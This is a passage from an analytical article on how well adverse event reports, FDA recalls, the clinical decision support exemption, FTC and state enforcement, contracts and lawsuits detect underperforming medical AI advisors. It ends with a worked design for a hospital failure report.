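Some failures of software are just as easy to recognise. Babic and colleagues describe two reports that the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets staff monitor patients remotely, had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Nobody was seriously hurt, but a single report of this kind should be enough to start an investigation, because the next patient could die. Another report, which Reuters dates to June 2025, alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound images, was labelling fetal structures as the wrong body parts, a mistake a user can see on the screen. Samsung Medison, which owns the product, replied that the report did not indicate any safety issue.

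Errors that a user cannot see at a glance are much harder to confirm from adverse event reports. Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors, which use AI to sort true alerts from false ones, had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the other reports to problems with how the data were displayed. The company already warns that its AI can misclassify real abnormal rhythms. Judging whether the monitors miss more than they should would require knowing how many abnormal rhythms they detected and how many they missed without anyone noticing.

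## What recalls of AI devices show

A company may have to recall a product if an adverse event report or its own tests reveal a fault. A recall is better evidence of a fault than a single report, because the company has acted on the problem and the FDA has judged that the product broke the law. But a company cannot recall a product for a fault that nobody has noticed, and wrong advice is easy to overlook.

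### How a recall works

Companies start nearly all recalls themselves. According to the FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?*, a company can either remove a device from where people use it or correct it there. A correction may be a repair, a changed setting or a new label.

A company that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must tell the FDA within 10 working days of starting. The FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* adds that the company need not wait for the agency's review before going ahead. The FDA then assesses the danger and decides whether the device broke the law. If the device did not, the company's action does not count as a recall.

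The FDA puts each recall into one of three classes. In Class I, the device has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. In Class II, the device may cause temporary or reversible harm, or has a remote chance of causing serious harm. In Class III, harm is unlikely, and the company does not have to report the correction, though it must keep a record of it. This order is the reverse of the FDA's device classes, in which Class III is the riskiest. The FDA can order a recall, but it has rarely needed to.

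Companies usually correct software where it is installed, because most software has nothing to send back. The FDA's *Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements* (2014) gives the example of an infusion pump that delivers too little of a drug because of a computation error. The company sends staff to install new software at each hospital. This is a recall, even though the pumps stay at the hospital and may be back in use the same day.

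Under the same guidance, some updates are not recalls. Suppose a company sells a blood test with a stated sensitivity of 95%, finds two years later that it has fallen to 90%, and modifies the tests in use to bring it back to 95%. The FDA would generally consider this a recall. If the sensitivity had still been 95% and the company had raised it to 98%, the FDA would generally consider it an enhancement.

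An AI advisor whose sensitivity had fallen in the same way should therefore be a candidate for recall. But to show the fall, the company would need to have stated a sensitivity figure and measured the product again after launch. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 166 of 691 AI devices had a sensitivity figure in the FDA's public summaries. Sensitivity does not apply to some of the others, and some may state a figure in their labelling. For the rest, it is hard to see what sensitivity would count as too low. The company is also the first to decide whether an update repairs a violation or improves a sound product.

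### How the faults came to light

Caption Health sold software that estimates ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat, from ultrasound videos. In May 2021 the company told customers that version 1.2.0 used video frames it should have left out, which could make the estimate wrong. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Caption Interpretation Auto Ejection Fraction Software* (2021) records that the recall covered 15 systems in five states. The company phoned its customers, emailed them the next day, and asked them to check every estimate carefully until it had updated their systems. The FDA closed the recall in January 2023.

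The recall records contain no clearer case of wrong algorithm output than this one, but the FDA's entry omits how the company discovered the fault. Users would have had trouble noticing it, because it could also distort the software's image-quality score, which might otherwise have warned them.

The fault in Insulet's Omnipod 5, an insulin pump that patients can control from a phone, was easier to see. The Android app's dose calculator sometimes failed to record a decimal point, so a patient who needed 0.3 units of insulin could receive 3. Insulet learned of the fault from reports it received and released a corrected app on 7 December 2023 (Fierce Biotech, 2024). The FDA put the recall in Class I because such an overdose can cause dangerously low blood sugar. *Insulet has a Class I recall for the Omnipod 5 Android App* (Whooley, 2024) gives the number of affected devices as 28,919 and describes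 the recall as a correction, not a removal.

The pump also has an algorithm that adjusts insulin delivery using predicted blood sugar, but the reported fault was in handling a typed number. Patients who know the dose they typed can notice a different one on the screen, but they would have nothing to compare a slightly wrong blood sugar prediction with.

The third case is iRhythm's Zio AT, a patch that monitors the heart's rhythm and sends abnormal events for review. In a warning letter, the FDA (2023) objected that iRhythm was marketing it for "high-risk patients" and "near real-time monitoring". The agency had cleared it only for long-term monitoring of patients who were not critically ill and did not need real-time monitoring. MassDevice reports that the patch also stopped transmitting data for review after 100 patient-triggered events or 500 device-detected ones, a limit its labelling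 did not mention.

Customer complaints and an FDA inspection revealed the problems in this case. In iRhythm's files, inspectors found an October 2021 complaint reporting that a patient had died while wearing the patch and that the prescribing clinic had not received immediate notice of the abnormal rhythm. An April 2022 complaint described a patient with 32 minutes of a sustained fast rhythm. The complaint excerpts do not establish that earlier notice would have saved the first patient, and the inspectors criticized how the company followed up on such problems.

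iRhythm's recall was a Class II update to the labelling. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0183-2023*, a copy of the agency's record, lists the transmission limits and a delay in notices until someone had registered the patient. When a product does less than its users expect, a company can improve the product or correct the description, and both can count as a recall. A hospital that reads only the word "corrected" cannot tell which has happened.

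Recalls for plain inaccuracy seem to be rare. Lin and colleagues linked 40 of their 691 devices to 113 recalls and gave at least one example of a recall reason for each device. Only one example is low sensitivity in a software product, which delayed diagnosis and treatment. Others include a short battery life, a probe handle that might crack, images that appeared flipped, and software that could bring up another patient's scan during a comparison. Some devices had many recalls but only one or two examples, so inaccuracy may have caused more recalls than the list suggests.

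### Sixty devices or forty-three

The most widely reported count comes from Lee, Kramer and colleagues in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2025). They searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for 950 AI devices and linked 60 of them (6.3%) to 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 events (60%), delayed or lost function for 44, physical hazards for 14 and biochemical hazards for 13.

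The category "diagnostic or measurement errors" probably covers much more than bad advice from an algorithm. Lin and colleagues' examples include false positives from badly made chemical probes and false negatives from weak reagents, neither of which is a software fault. The official causes are no more specific. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, found that "software design" was the recorded cause of 42% of 162 recalls of AI devices, against 7% of recalls of other devices with 510(k) clearance. The FDA gave that cause both for Caption Health's wrong estimates and for a 2025 recall of the Omnipod 5 iPhone app, which, according to the FDA's record, could duplicate a digit when a user magnified the screen. Chen and colleagues add that the analysis behind these causes comes mainly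 from the manufacturers, who were still investigating 23% of the AI recalls.

Lee and colleagues also found that 79 of the 182 events (43%) came within 12 months of clearance, about double the share for 510(k) devices in general. Recent clearances may inflate this share, because a device cleared in early 2024 could only have had an early recall by November. Their survival estimates allow for this and still show a higher risk at the start. An estimated 3.4% of devices had a first recall within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five, which is about 1.6% a year in years two and three and 0.9% a year in years four and five. A hospital that buys a newly cleared device should therefore check it most closely in the first year after clearance.

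*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) reported that only 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) had been recalled. The studies cover mostly the same products.

| Study | AI devices | Recalls up to | Devices with a recall | Recall events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 3 November 2024 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 |
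| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 31 August 2024 | 43 (4.8%) | Not counted |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 15–30 November 2024 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |

Lee and colleagues covered 47 more devices and about three more months of recalls. The extra devices could explain the 17 extra recalled products only if more than a third of those devices had already had a recall, which is very unlikely. The extra months would add some, but probably fewer than ten at the rates above.

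The rest of the gap probably comes from how the researchers matched recalls to devices. Ren and colleagues measured the time from authorisation to recall, so a recall that began before authorisation does not fit their analysis. Lee and colleagues' chart of recall times has a separate bar for recalls "prior" to clearance. Such recalls may belong to an older version of the product, or to a family of products recalled together. Lee and colleagues also counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a single fault in five related scanners could account for five of their 182 events.

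Neither count is official. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told Healthcare Brew that it "is not able to confirm" Lee and colleagues' numbers. Public companies accounted for about 92% of the recalls and 53% of the devices, but the same article misreports these figures as recall rates of about 92% for public companies' devices and 53% for private companies'.

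### Do untested devices have more recalls?

Both studies examined whether companies recall more of the devices that reached the market without clinical testing. Ren and colleagues' raw figures suggest that they do.

| Group of devices | Devices | With a recall | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No clinical performance study | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information about studies missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |
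| Software alone | 664 | 14 | 2.1% |
| Hardware and software together | 239 | 29 | 12.1% |

Devices without a study had three times the recall rate of devices with one. Lee and colleagues similarly found that the odds of a recall (the number of devices recalled divided by the number not recalled) were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation. Tinglong Dai, the study's senior researcher, told MedTech Dive that he considers the lack of clinical trials one of the most important drivers of recalls. He suggested that the FDA should be able to revoke a clearance after five years if nobody has published clinical data or other proof that the device works.

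Hardware is another possible explanation. In the table's last two rows, devices with hardware had nearly six times the recall rate of software alone. If they were also less likely to have a clinical study, studies could appear to reduce recalls without having any effect. Ren and colleagues do not report how many devices with hardware had a study, but their totals allow for this. If 212 of the 398 devices without a known study had hardware, but only 27 of the 505 with a study did, the recall rates would be 7.4% without a known study and 2.6% with one, even if studies made no difference. Those are almost exactly the rates Ren and colleagues found. The real split is probably less extreme, so hardware may explain only part of the gap.

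Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and more than 30 other factors, and reported each factor's effect as a hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 would mean that, at any given time, devices in one group that had not yet had a recall were twice as likely to get one as those in the other group. After adjustment, the ratio for devices with missing study information was 1.39, compared with devices that had a study. The raw recall rates had differed almost threefold.

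The ratio of 1.39 is uncertain. If Ren and colleagues' model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.84 and 3.52 (the 95% credible interval). At the low end, missing information would be associated with 16% fewer recalls, and at the high end with three and a half times as many. The data are therefore consistent with a substantial effect or none. Ren and colleagues still call this an association because they require an 80% probability that the ratio is above 1, which leaves up to a one in five chance that the relation is absent or reversed.

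The difference becomes small in the model's estimates for a typical device. For a scanner or similar radiology device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year is 3.7% with a clinical study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% where the information is missing. The interval around the 3.7% estimate runs from 1.2% to 12.7%, which includes the other two estimates.

But the adjusted figure may also understate the value of testing. With only 43 recalls and so many factors, Ren and colleagues used a method that assumes most factors matter little and pulls weak effects towards zero. Some of the fall from nearly 3 to 1.39 may come from that assumption. They also adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers had reported. If poor testing leads to more such problems, and these lead to recalls, the adjustment removes part of the effect they wanted to measure. Untested devices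 probably have somewhat more recalls than tested ones, but less than three times as many.

Lee and colleagues adjusted for manufacturer type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020, but not for hardware, so their 2.8 is open to the same objection as the raw figures.

### Why public companies have more recalls

Public companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but had 92% of the recalls and 99% of the recalled units. The odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for their devices (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch products too fast, and call for more research. Dai told Healthcare Brew that the result surprised him because he had expected public companies to manage risk better.

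Pressure from investors is one possible explanation, but there are more ordinary ones. Large public companies make many of the scanners and other machines on the FDA's list, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for that. These companies also sell more units, and a product used in 2,000 hospitals has many more chances to draw a complaint than one used in 15. They are also likely to have more staff to investigate complaints and file the paperwork. A start-up might fix the same software fault in its next update without considering whether the fix was a recall. Comparing recalls per unit sold, separately for hardware and software, would help to decide between these explanations.

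### What a low recall rate can mean

Companies had recalled only 14 (2.1%) of the 664 software-only devices in Ren and colleagues' study. This does not prove that AI advisors are reliable, because a product is counted only if it has a fault, someone finds the fault, and the company and the FDA treat the fix as a recall. The rate would be the same if 2.1% of products were faulty and every fault led to a recall, or if 21% were faulty and one fault in ten led to a recall.

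The one-in-ten figure is invented, but there are reasons to think that many software faults go uncounted. A wrong answer is harder to notice than a cracked handle. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not include software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls. Companies update software often, and users who get a better version have little reason to ask what was wrong with the old one.

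Recalls also depend partly on how closely devices are watched. Lin and colleagues found that 14 of the 36 devices with an adverse event report had been recalled (39%), compared with 26 of the 655 without a report (4%). Ren and colleagues also included the safety notices that manufacturers send to customers in Europe, collected from regulators' websites in 18 countries. Of the 16 devices that had both a notice and an American report, 8 had been recalled. Some of this is expected, since faulty devices should attract both reports and recalls. But a device that nobody watches closely will have neither, even if it is faulty.

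Of the 43 recalled devices Ren and colleagues studied, 22 had no adverse event report and no European notice. The manufacturers may have found the faults through their own testing or through complaints that never became reports. Ren and colleagues matched reports to devices by name, so they may also have missed some. Another seven had a European notice but no American report, so a buyer who searches only MAUDE could miss about two-thirds of the recalled devices.

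Ren and colleagues conclude that problems with how people use AI devices "most often triggered recalls". This goes further than their data, because they took the problem types from reports and safety notices, not from the stated reasons for the recalls. Of 31 devices with a reported usage problem, 12 were recalled, possibly for other reasons. The adjusted hazard ratio is 3.33, with an interval of 0.97 to 10.71, so a link between usage problems and recalls is plausible but uncertain.

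Stroke software better illustrates what recall counts leave out. The American College of Radiology (2023) reported on an independent study of two FDA-cleared products that flag scans with a blocked large artery in the brain. Using data from two American medical centres, the researchers found that, under certain conditions of local practice, the products did worse than their makers had reported. They detected this by comparing the software's answers with what the scans showed, much as in the silent test and chart audit described earlier.

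The FDA has also warned doctors about products of this kind. Its letter *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* says that the software may not have been designed or tested to check every artery in the brain. A doctor who did not know this might take the absence of an alert as a sign that all the arteries were clear. The letter addresses this difference between what users expect and what tests have shown, but it is not a recall, so it would not appear in any of the counts above.

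A hospital can learn a good deal from a product's recalls. The FDA's database gives the affected versions, the reason and the date, and the hospital can ask the company who found the fault, how long it had been there, and how many patients it affected. A company that found a loss of accuracy through its own monitoring and corrected it within weeks may be a safer supplier than one with no recalls and no monitoring. The hospital should also ask for the company's records of corrections that it did not report to the FDA, and for the results behind any update described as an improvement in accuracy. If the old version had fallen below its advertised accuracy, the company should probably have handled the update as a recall.

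## Advisors that device reporting rules do not reach

Adverse event reports and recalls cover only products that legally count as medical devices, and some AI advisors do not. Nobody has to tell the FDA when one of these advisors contributes to a death, and fixing one does not count as a recall. A buyer therefore needs to know whether the FDA's databases would include a product before treating the absence of records as reassuring.

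### The four criteria

The dividing line comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018) describes the five categories of software that the Act took out of the definition of a device. Four are for administration, healthy living, record-keeping and moving data. The fifth is a subset of clinical decision support, the legal term that covers many AI advisors. To be exempt, decision support software must meet all four of these criteria:

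- **Inputs:** it does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or body sensors, or patterns of repeated measurements.
- **Information:** it works on medical information, such as symptoms, a single test result, a radiologist's written report or a clinical guideline.
- **Recommendation:** it gives recommendations to a health care professional, not to a patient.
- **Review:** it lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

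FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria, but it is guidance and does not bind companies. Companies decide for themselves whether their software is exempt, and FDA's *Software Function Intended to Provide Clinical Decision Support* lists questions to help them decide. A buyer should ask the seller for its written answer on each criterion.

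This exemption differs from the one Harrison.ai wanted. If the FDA had excused the company's radiology software from review before sale, the software would still have been a device, with the same reporting duties.

Some of the FDA's distinctions depend on how urgent a decision is. A tool that estimates a patient's risk of future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and one blood test is of little concern to the agency, but a tool that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours is a device. Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials, explain in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the second tool fails the review criterion because a clinician in a hurry cannot check its reasoning. A sepsis alarm is a device for the same reason, which would seem to include alerts like Epic's. But the law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's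 Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has not defined "time critical". Software for a decision that can wait until the evening could therefore be classified either way.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), the previous version of the FDA's guidance, notes that the health secretary may also end an exemption by final order, after a comment period, if the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Gathering evidence for such an order is difficult because the makers of exempt products do not have to send the FDA any reports.

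### The change of January 2026

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA warned that clinicians are more likely to accept an answer when it is the only one shown than when it appears in a list. Software that gave a specific diagnosis or treatment therefore failed the recommendation criterion. Under the guidance issued on 6 January 2026, software that gives a single specific answer still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January with a minor correction.

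Such a product is legally a device, so the duty to report adverse events still applies, but the FDA has announced that it does not plan to enforce that duty.

The FDA's examples include software that recommends one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It gives no general test for deciding when only one option is appropriate, so the seller decides first. In cancer care, deciding that only one option is appropriate would often be wrong. The panel of oncologists accepted both treatments in 53 of 147 pairs where Watson's choice differed from that of the doctors at Bumrungrad.

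### Three advisors and the criteria

Suppose a company today launched a product like Watson for Oncology, in which a nurse types in the facts of a case and the software ranks the treatments. Software that takes typed facts, a pathologist's diagnosis or the result of an FDA-authorised gene test meets the inputs criterion, but software that reads the file of gene variants from a sequencing machine does not. The patient's record and published studies count as medical information, and a ranked list counts as a recommendation. The remaining question is whether an oncologist can see why the software ranked the treatments as it did.

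In one FDA example, software that ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies is exempt if it gives the oncologist the full study reports, a summary of how strong each study is, and the studies that best match the patient. In another, software that ranks depression treatments in much the same way is a device because it leaves out the full reports and does not identify the best-matching studies.

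Watson for Oncology, as IBM sold it in 2017, looks more like the depression tool, since Taewoo Kang could not find out why it had applied a study to his patients. IBM might still have met the criterion, because the FDA accepts an expert panel as a basis for recommendations. But to follow the FDA's advice, IBM would have had to tell customers how it had trained the software and how the software had performed in tests.

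Software that marks suspicious spots on a CT scan is clearly a device, whatever else it does, because it analyses a medical image. A program that works only from the radiologist's written findings can fall outside the device rules, even if it suggests the same diagnosis. One product may do both, so a buyer should ask which of its functions the FDA has reviewed.

A general chatbot is the hardest to classify. The FDA treats software that advises patients or caregivers as a device, though it does not enforce the rules for some low-risk kinds. But whether software is a device depends on what its maker intends it for, and a company can say that its chatbot is a general assistant, not meant for diagnosis. That position is weaker if the company advertises the chatbot for checking symptoms.

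A doctor may ask the chatbot the same question. A typed description meets the inputs criterion, but an uploaded X-ray does not. A list of possible diagnoses is a recommendation. The chatbot may not meet the review criterion, because a language model can give convincing reasons that did not produce its answer, or cite sources that do not support it, as Ferber and colleagues' cancer system sometimes did. If the patient has a sudden, severe headache, the question is also urgent.

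| Criterion | Cancer treatment recommender | Software that reads scans | General chatbot asked about symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Meets it with typed facts, but not with raw gene data | Fails | Meets it with text, but not with an uploaded scan |
| Information | Meets it | Fails | Meets it if the answer rests on reliable medical sources |
| Recommendation | Meets it with a ranked list; one treatment alone depends on the 2026 policy | Usually fails, because it gives a specific finding | Fails if a patient asks; a list for a clinician meets it |
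| Review | Meets it only if the oncologist can see the basis | Makes no difference | Doubtful, and fails in an emergency |
| Likely result | Exempt if it explains itself | Device | Depends mostly on what the maker says it is for |

### Do clinicians check the advice?

One argument for the exemption is that reviewing each product would delay useful software for little gain in safety. Many exempt tools warn about drug interactions or remind a doctor that a patient is due for a vaccine, and a clinician can check that sort of advice in seconds. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software*, reports that the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, wanted to "let doctors choose from a competitive marketplace". Makary also argued that the agency's old model of approval does not suit software that keeps improving.

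Some lawyers also thought the 2022 guidance went beyond what Congress had allowed and in effect regulated the practice of medicine, and an industry group petitioned the FDA to withdraw it. As a side effect of the old policy, a company whose software had found the one right answer could avoid regulation by adding a worse one to make a list. In its October comments on the FDA's discussion paper about generative AI, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the agency to keep exempt functions outside the term "device".

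Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual that the FDA made changes of this size without asking for public comment. *Clinical Decision Support* (2026), from the DocNotes blog, agrees that clinicians should understand a recommendation but doubts that this will work in practice because explanations will vary in quality. It also raises concerns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. The FDA still discusses this bias in the new guidance but has dropped its warning about single answers. The law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), notes that the agency's only cited source on the subject is an article from 2004.

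In a newer study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%. The radiologists had the mammograms in front of them, so they could review the basis for each suggestion about as well as anyone could.

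Explanations may not help much either. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. On their own, the clinicians were correct about 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its answer, the drop was 9.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Highlighting is a poor sort of explanation, and a list of matching studies might work better. Both experiments also used image-reading software, which is not exempt, so they are indirect evidence about exempt software.

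Clinicians do not always defer to an advisor, as the doctors who had GPT-4 in Goh and colleagues' study showed. The exemption's safety depends on how often they reject bad advice. In a made-up example, clinicians working alone choose wrongly for 60 of 1,000 patients, and an advisor is wrong for 100. Clinicians who see the advice also wrongly reject good advice for 10 patients. If they catch 70 of the advisor's 100 errors, 40 patients get the wrong treatment, 20 fewer than without the advisor. If they catch only 40, 70 patients get the wrong treatment, 10 more than without it. Clinicians have to catch half the advisor's errors to do as well as they would alone.

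The FDA recommends that makers of exempt software describe their validation studies, but nobody has to measure how many errors clinicians catch. The exemption seems reasonable for drug interaction warnings but much less so for a cancer advisor in a hospital without oncologists, where the staff probably cannot catch many errors.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

Sellers of exempt advisors must still obey other laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against false advertising whether or not the product is a device. Its case against Workado, which sold software that detects AI-written text, involved a problem similar to exaggerated claims for a medical advisor. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but when the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it reported that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text,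 about the same as chance. The agency alleged that Workado had trained or adjusted the software to work well only on academic writing. On a claim sheet, this mismatch would have appeared under "patients", or in this case "texts".

The FTC did not have to prove that Workado's 98% figure was false. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), the complaint alleged that the figure was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked adequate support when it made the claim. A company that advertises a 95% success rate for a cancer advisor it has never tested could therefore break the law even if the figure turned out to be right. This rule helps buyers because sellers must have evidence before they make a claim.

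The FTC's final order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The company must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send the agency compliance reports. The terms the FTC listed include no fine, but each violation of such an order can cost up to $53,088.

These cases can benefit hospitals as well as individual consumers. In August, the FTC (2026) finalised orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms must pay $930,000 over a marketing service that they falsely described as powered by AI. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) took the Cox case as a sign that the agency will act when the misled customers are businesses. Penalties can still be small. CFO Dive reports that Air AI, which the FTC accused of misleading small businesses, agreed to an $18 million judgment, but its operators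 will pay only $50,000 because they cannot afford the rest.

Most of these cases begin after a product has disappointed someone, but the FTC can also demand documents before it has proved anything. In October 2026 it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, adds that the demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover marketing materials, security incidents and safeguards. If a company's own tests contradict its advertising, such a demand could reveal it. But the investigation is about safety incidents and consumer harm in general, and neither article mentions the accuracy of medical advice.

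The FTC's interest in accuracy does not always help buyers of medical software. In July it proposed a policy on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the policy concerns developers who alter a model's output to comply with state laws, not companies that exaggerate what their products can do.

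Advertising law also offers little protection against drift. Suppose a seller had good evidence in 2024 for the figure it advertised, but the software has since got worse. The seller would need evidence that is still good to repeat the claim, but if it stops advertising, hospitals that bought the product in 2024 may have no false claim to complain about.

### State attorneys general

State attorneys general can enforce their states' consumer protection laws, as Texas did in its settlement with Pieces Technologies. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, among other harms. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific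 protections".

In these suits, the states can challenge what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT, the chatbot in the table above, without having to show that it is a medical device. They would have to prove that OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading, but a court could rule against the company without anyone measuring how often ChatGPT's medical advice is wrong.

### Transparency rules for health records

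A federal office in the health department certifies electronic health record software. From the start of 2025, the HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, required certified software that supplies predictive advice to let users see 31 facts about each predictive tool. These include the tool's intended use, the data behind it, its test results and how its maker monitors it. The rule applied whether or not the tool was a device, so it covered some advisors that the FDA does not regulate.

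The rule covered tools that the record company supplied, not a separate chatbot that a doctor opens in another window. For some entries, including results on data from outside the developer's own sources, the company could state that the information was not available. The office and the bodies that certify software for it could act if a required entry was missing, but they did not have to check whether the predictions were right. The rule therefore gave hospitals figures to test a tool against, but it was not a way to detect underperformance.

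In December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements in a deregulatory package called HTI-5. A hospital should check which of them are still in force before relying on them. It would be safer to write the entries it cares about into its contract, which a change in federal policy would not affect.

### Contracts

A contract is the only one of these routes that a hospital can design to catch poor performance early. The hospital can make the acceptance rule a binding term. For example, the seller could agree that the installed version will miss no more than 12 of 78 confirmed cases in a silent test, and that the hospital can otherwise cancel and get a refund. The hospital then has to prove only that the software missed 13 or more, not that the seller lied or that a patient was harmed. Repeating the test each year would also protect against drift.

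Software contracts often state that the written text is the whole agreement, so a buyer may have little recourse if the product falls short of a salesperson's promise or a demonstration. The buyer should therefore attach the completed claim sheet to the contract. It should also refuse any clause that bars it from sharing its test results, since other hospitals may have no other way to learn of a problem with an exempt product.

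Payment should also depend on results, unlike in MD Anderson's Watson project. A small clinic that cannot get better terms from a large seller could join a group of buyers or ask to see another hospital's test.

### Private lawsuits

An injured patient can sue the doctor, the hospital or the software company. To win against the company, the patient generally has to show that the product was defective or the company careless, and that this caused the injury. This is hard with an advisor because the patient may not know that the doctor used one, and if the patient was already very ill, the illness may explain the outcome just as well.

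The exemption adds another obstacle. It applies only if a clinician can review the software's advice, so the company will probably argue that the clinician should have caught the error. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care providers have asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for how these products perform, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. The request is about regulated devices, but the argument is at least as strong for exempt software, whose performance no regulator has reviewed.

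Lawsuits rarely detect a general loss of accuracy, because each concerns one person's injury. But a court can order a seller to hand over internal documents it has kept private, and slides like Andrew Norden's would have been very useful to a patient suing IBM. Companies often settle confidentially before trial, however, so the next hospital to buy the product learns nothing from the case.

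## Designing a failure report that catches underperformance

A hospital that measures an AI advisor's performance and finds it worse than advertised has no routine way to tell the other hospitals that use it, and no one outside the hospital's dispute with the seller may ever see the result. A useful failure report would include what adverse event reports leave out, above all how often people used the software and how often random checks found it wrong.

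### Why volunteered reports fail

Suppose doctors use an advisor 10,000 times a year. The seller advertises an error rate of 2%, but the true rate is 6%, so the software makes 600 errors a year instead of 200. Users notice a quarter of the errors and report one in twenty of those they notice. The number of reports a year is:

10,000 × 0.06 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 7.5

Whoever collects the reports gets about 7 a year, compared with the 2.5 expected at the advertised error rate. If 20 hospitals share the 10,000 uses equally, each files a report about once every two or three years, so no hospital sees a pattern.

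The recipient may not see one either, because, as with TruDi, very different situations produce the same number of reports.

| Situation | Uses | Errors | Noticed | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate of 2%, as advertised | 10,000 | 200 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Error rate of 6% | 10,000 | 600 | 150 | 7.5 |
| Error rate of 2%, but three times as many uses | 30,000 | 600 | 150 | 7.5 |
| Error rate of 6%, but users notice only one error in twelve | 10,000 | 600 | 50 | 2.5 |

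The last row is the most worrying. Users who trust an advisor check it less, so a product can make three times as many errors as its seller claims without drawing more complaints than a product whose claimed error rate is accurate.

Seven reports in a year could be useful evidence of underperformance if the recipient knew how many to expect. If the advertised 2% error rate would produce an average of 2.5 reports a year, six or more would arrive by chance in only about 4% of years. A product with a 6% error rate would average 7.5 reports and produce six or more in about 76% of years. But nobody knows what share of errors users notice or report, so the recipient can't calculate the expected number of reports, even from the number of uses. A seller could also divide 7.5 reports by 10,000 uses and present the result, 0.075%, as an error rate 27 times lower than the 2% it advertises.

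The monthly chart audit of 200 random outputs avoids this problem. It would find about 144 errors in a year instead of 48.

### The report, field by field

Suppose an advisor recommends an antibiotic and a dose for hospital patients. Over three months, one hospital's doctors used it 2,500 times, and its pharmacists checked 600 of the recommendations, chosen at random. The hospital's report on this invented product could look like this:

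| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | "At most 2% of recommendations contain an error", meaning anything that two pharmacists would change before the patient gets the drug |
| Software version | Release 4.2, with the name and version of the language model behind it; no changes during the quarter |
| Setting | Adult wards of a 600-bed city hospital, January to March; users mostly junior doctors |
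| Number of uses | 2,500 recommendations shown, and 40 requests that got no answer |
| Errors found by random audit | 36 of 600, or 6% |
| Disagreements and overrides | Doctors rejected 9 of the 36 wrong recommendations and 34 of the 564 right ones |
| Subgroup results | Patients with reduced kidney function, 15 errors in 120; all others, 21 in 480 |
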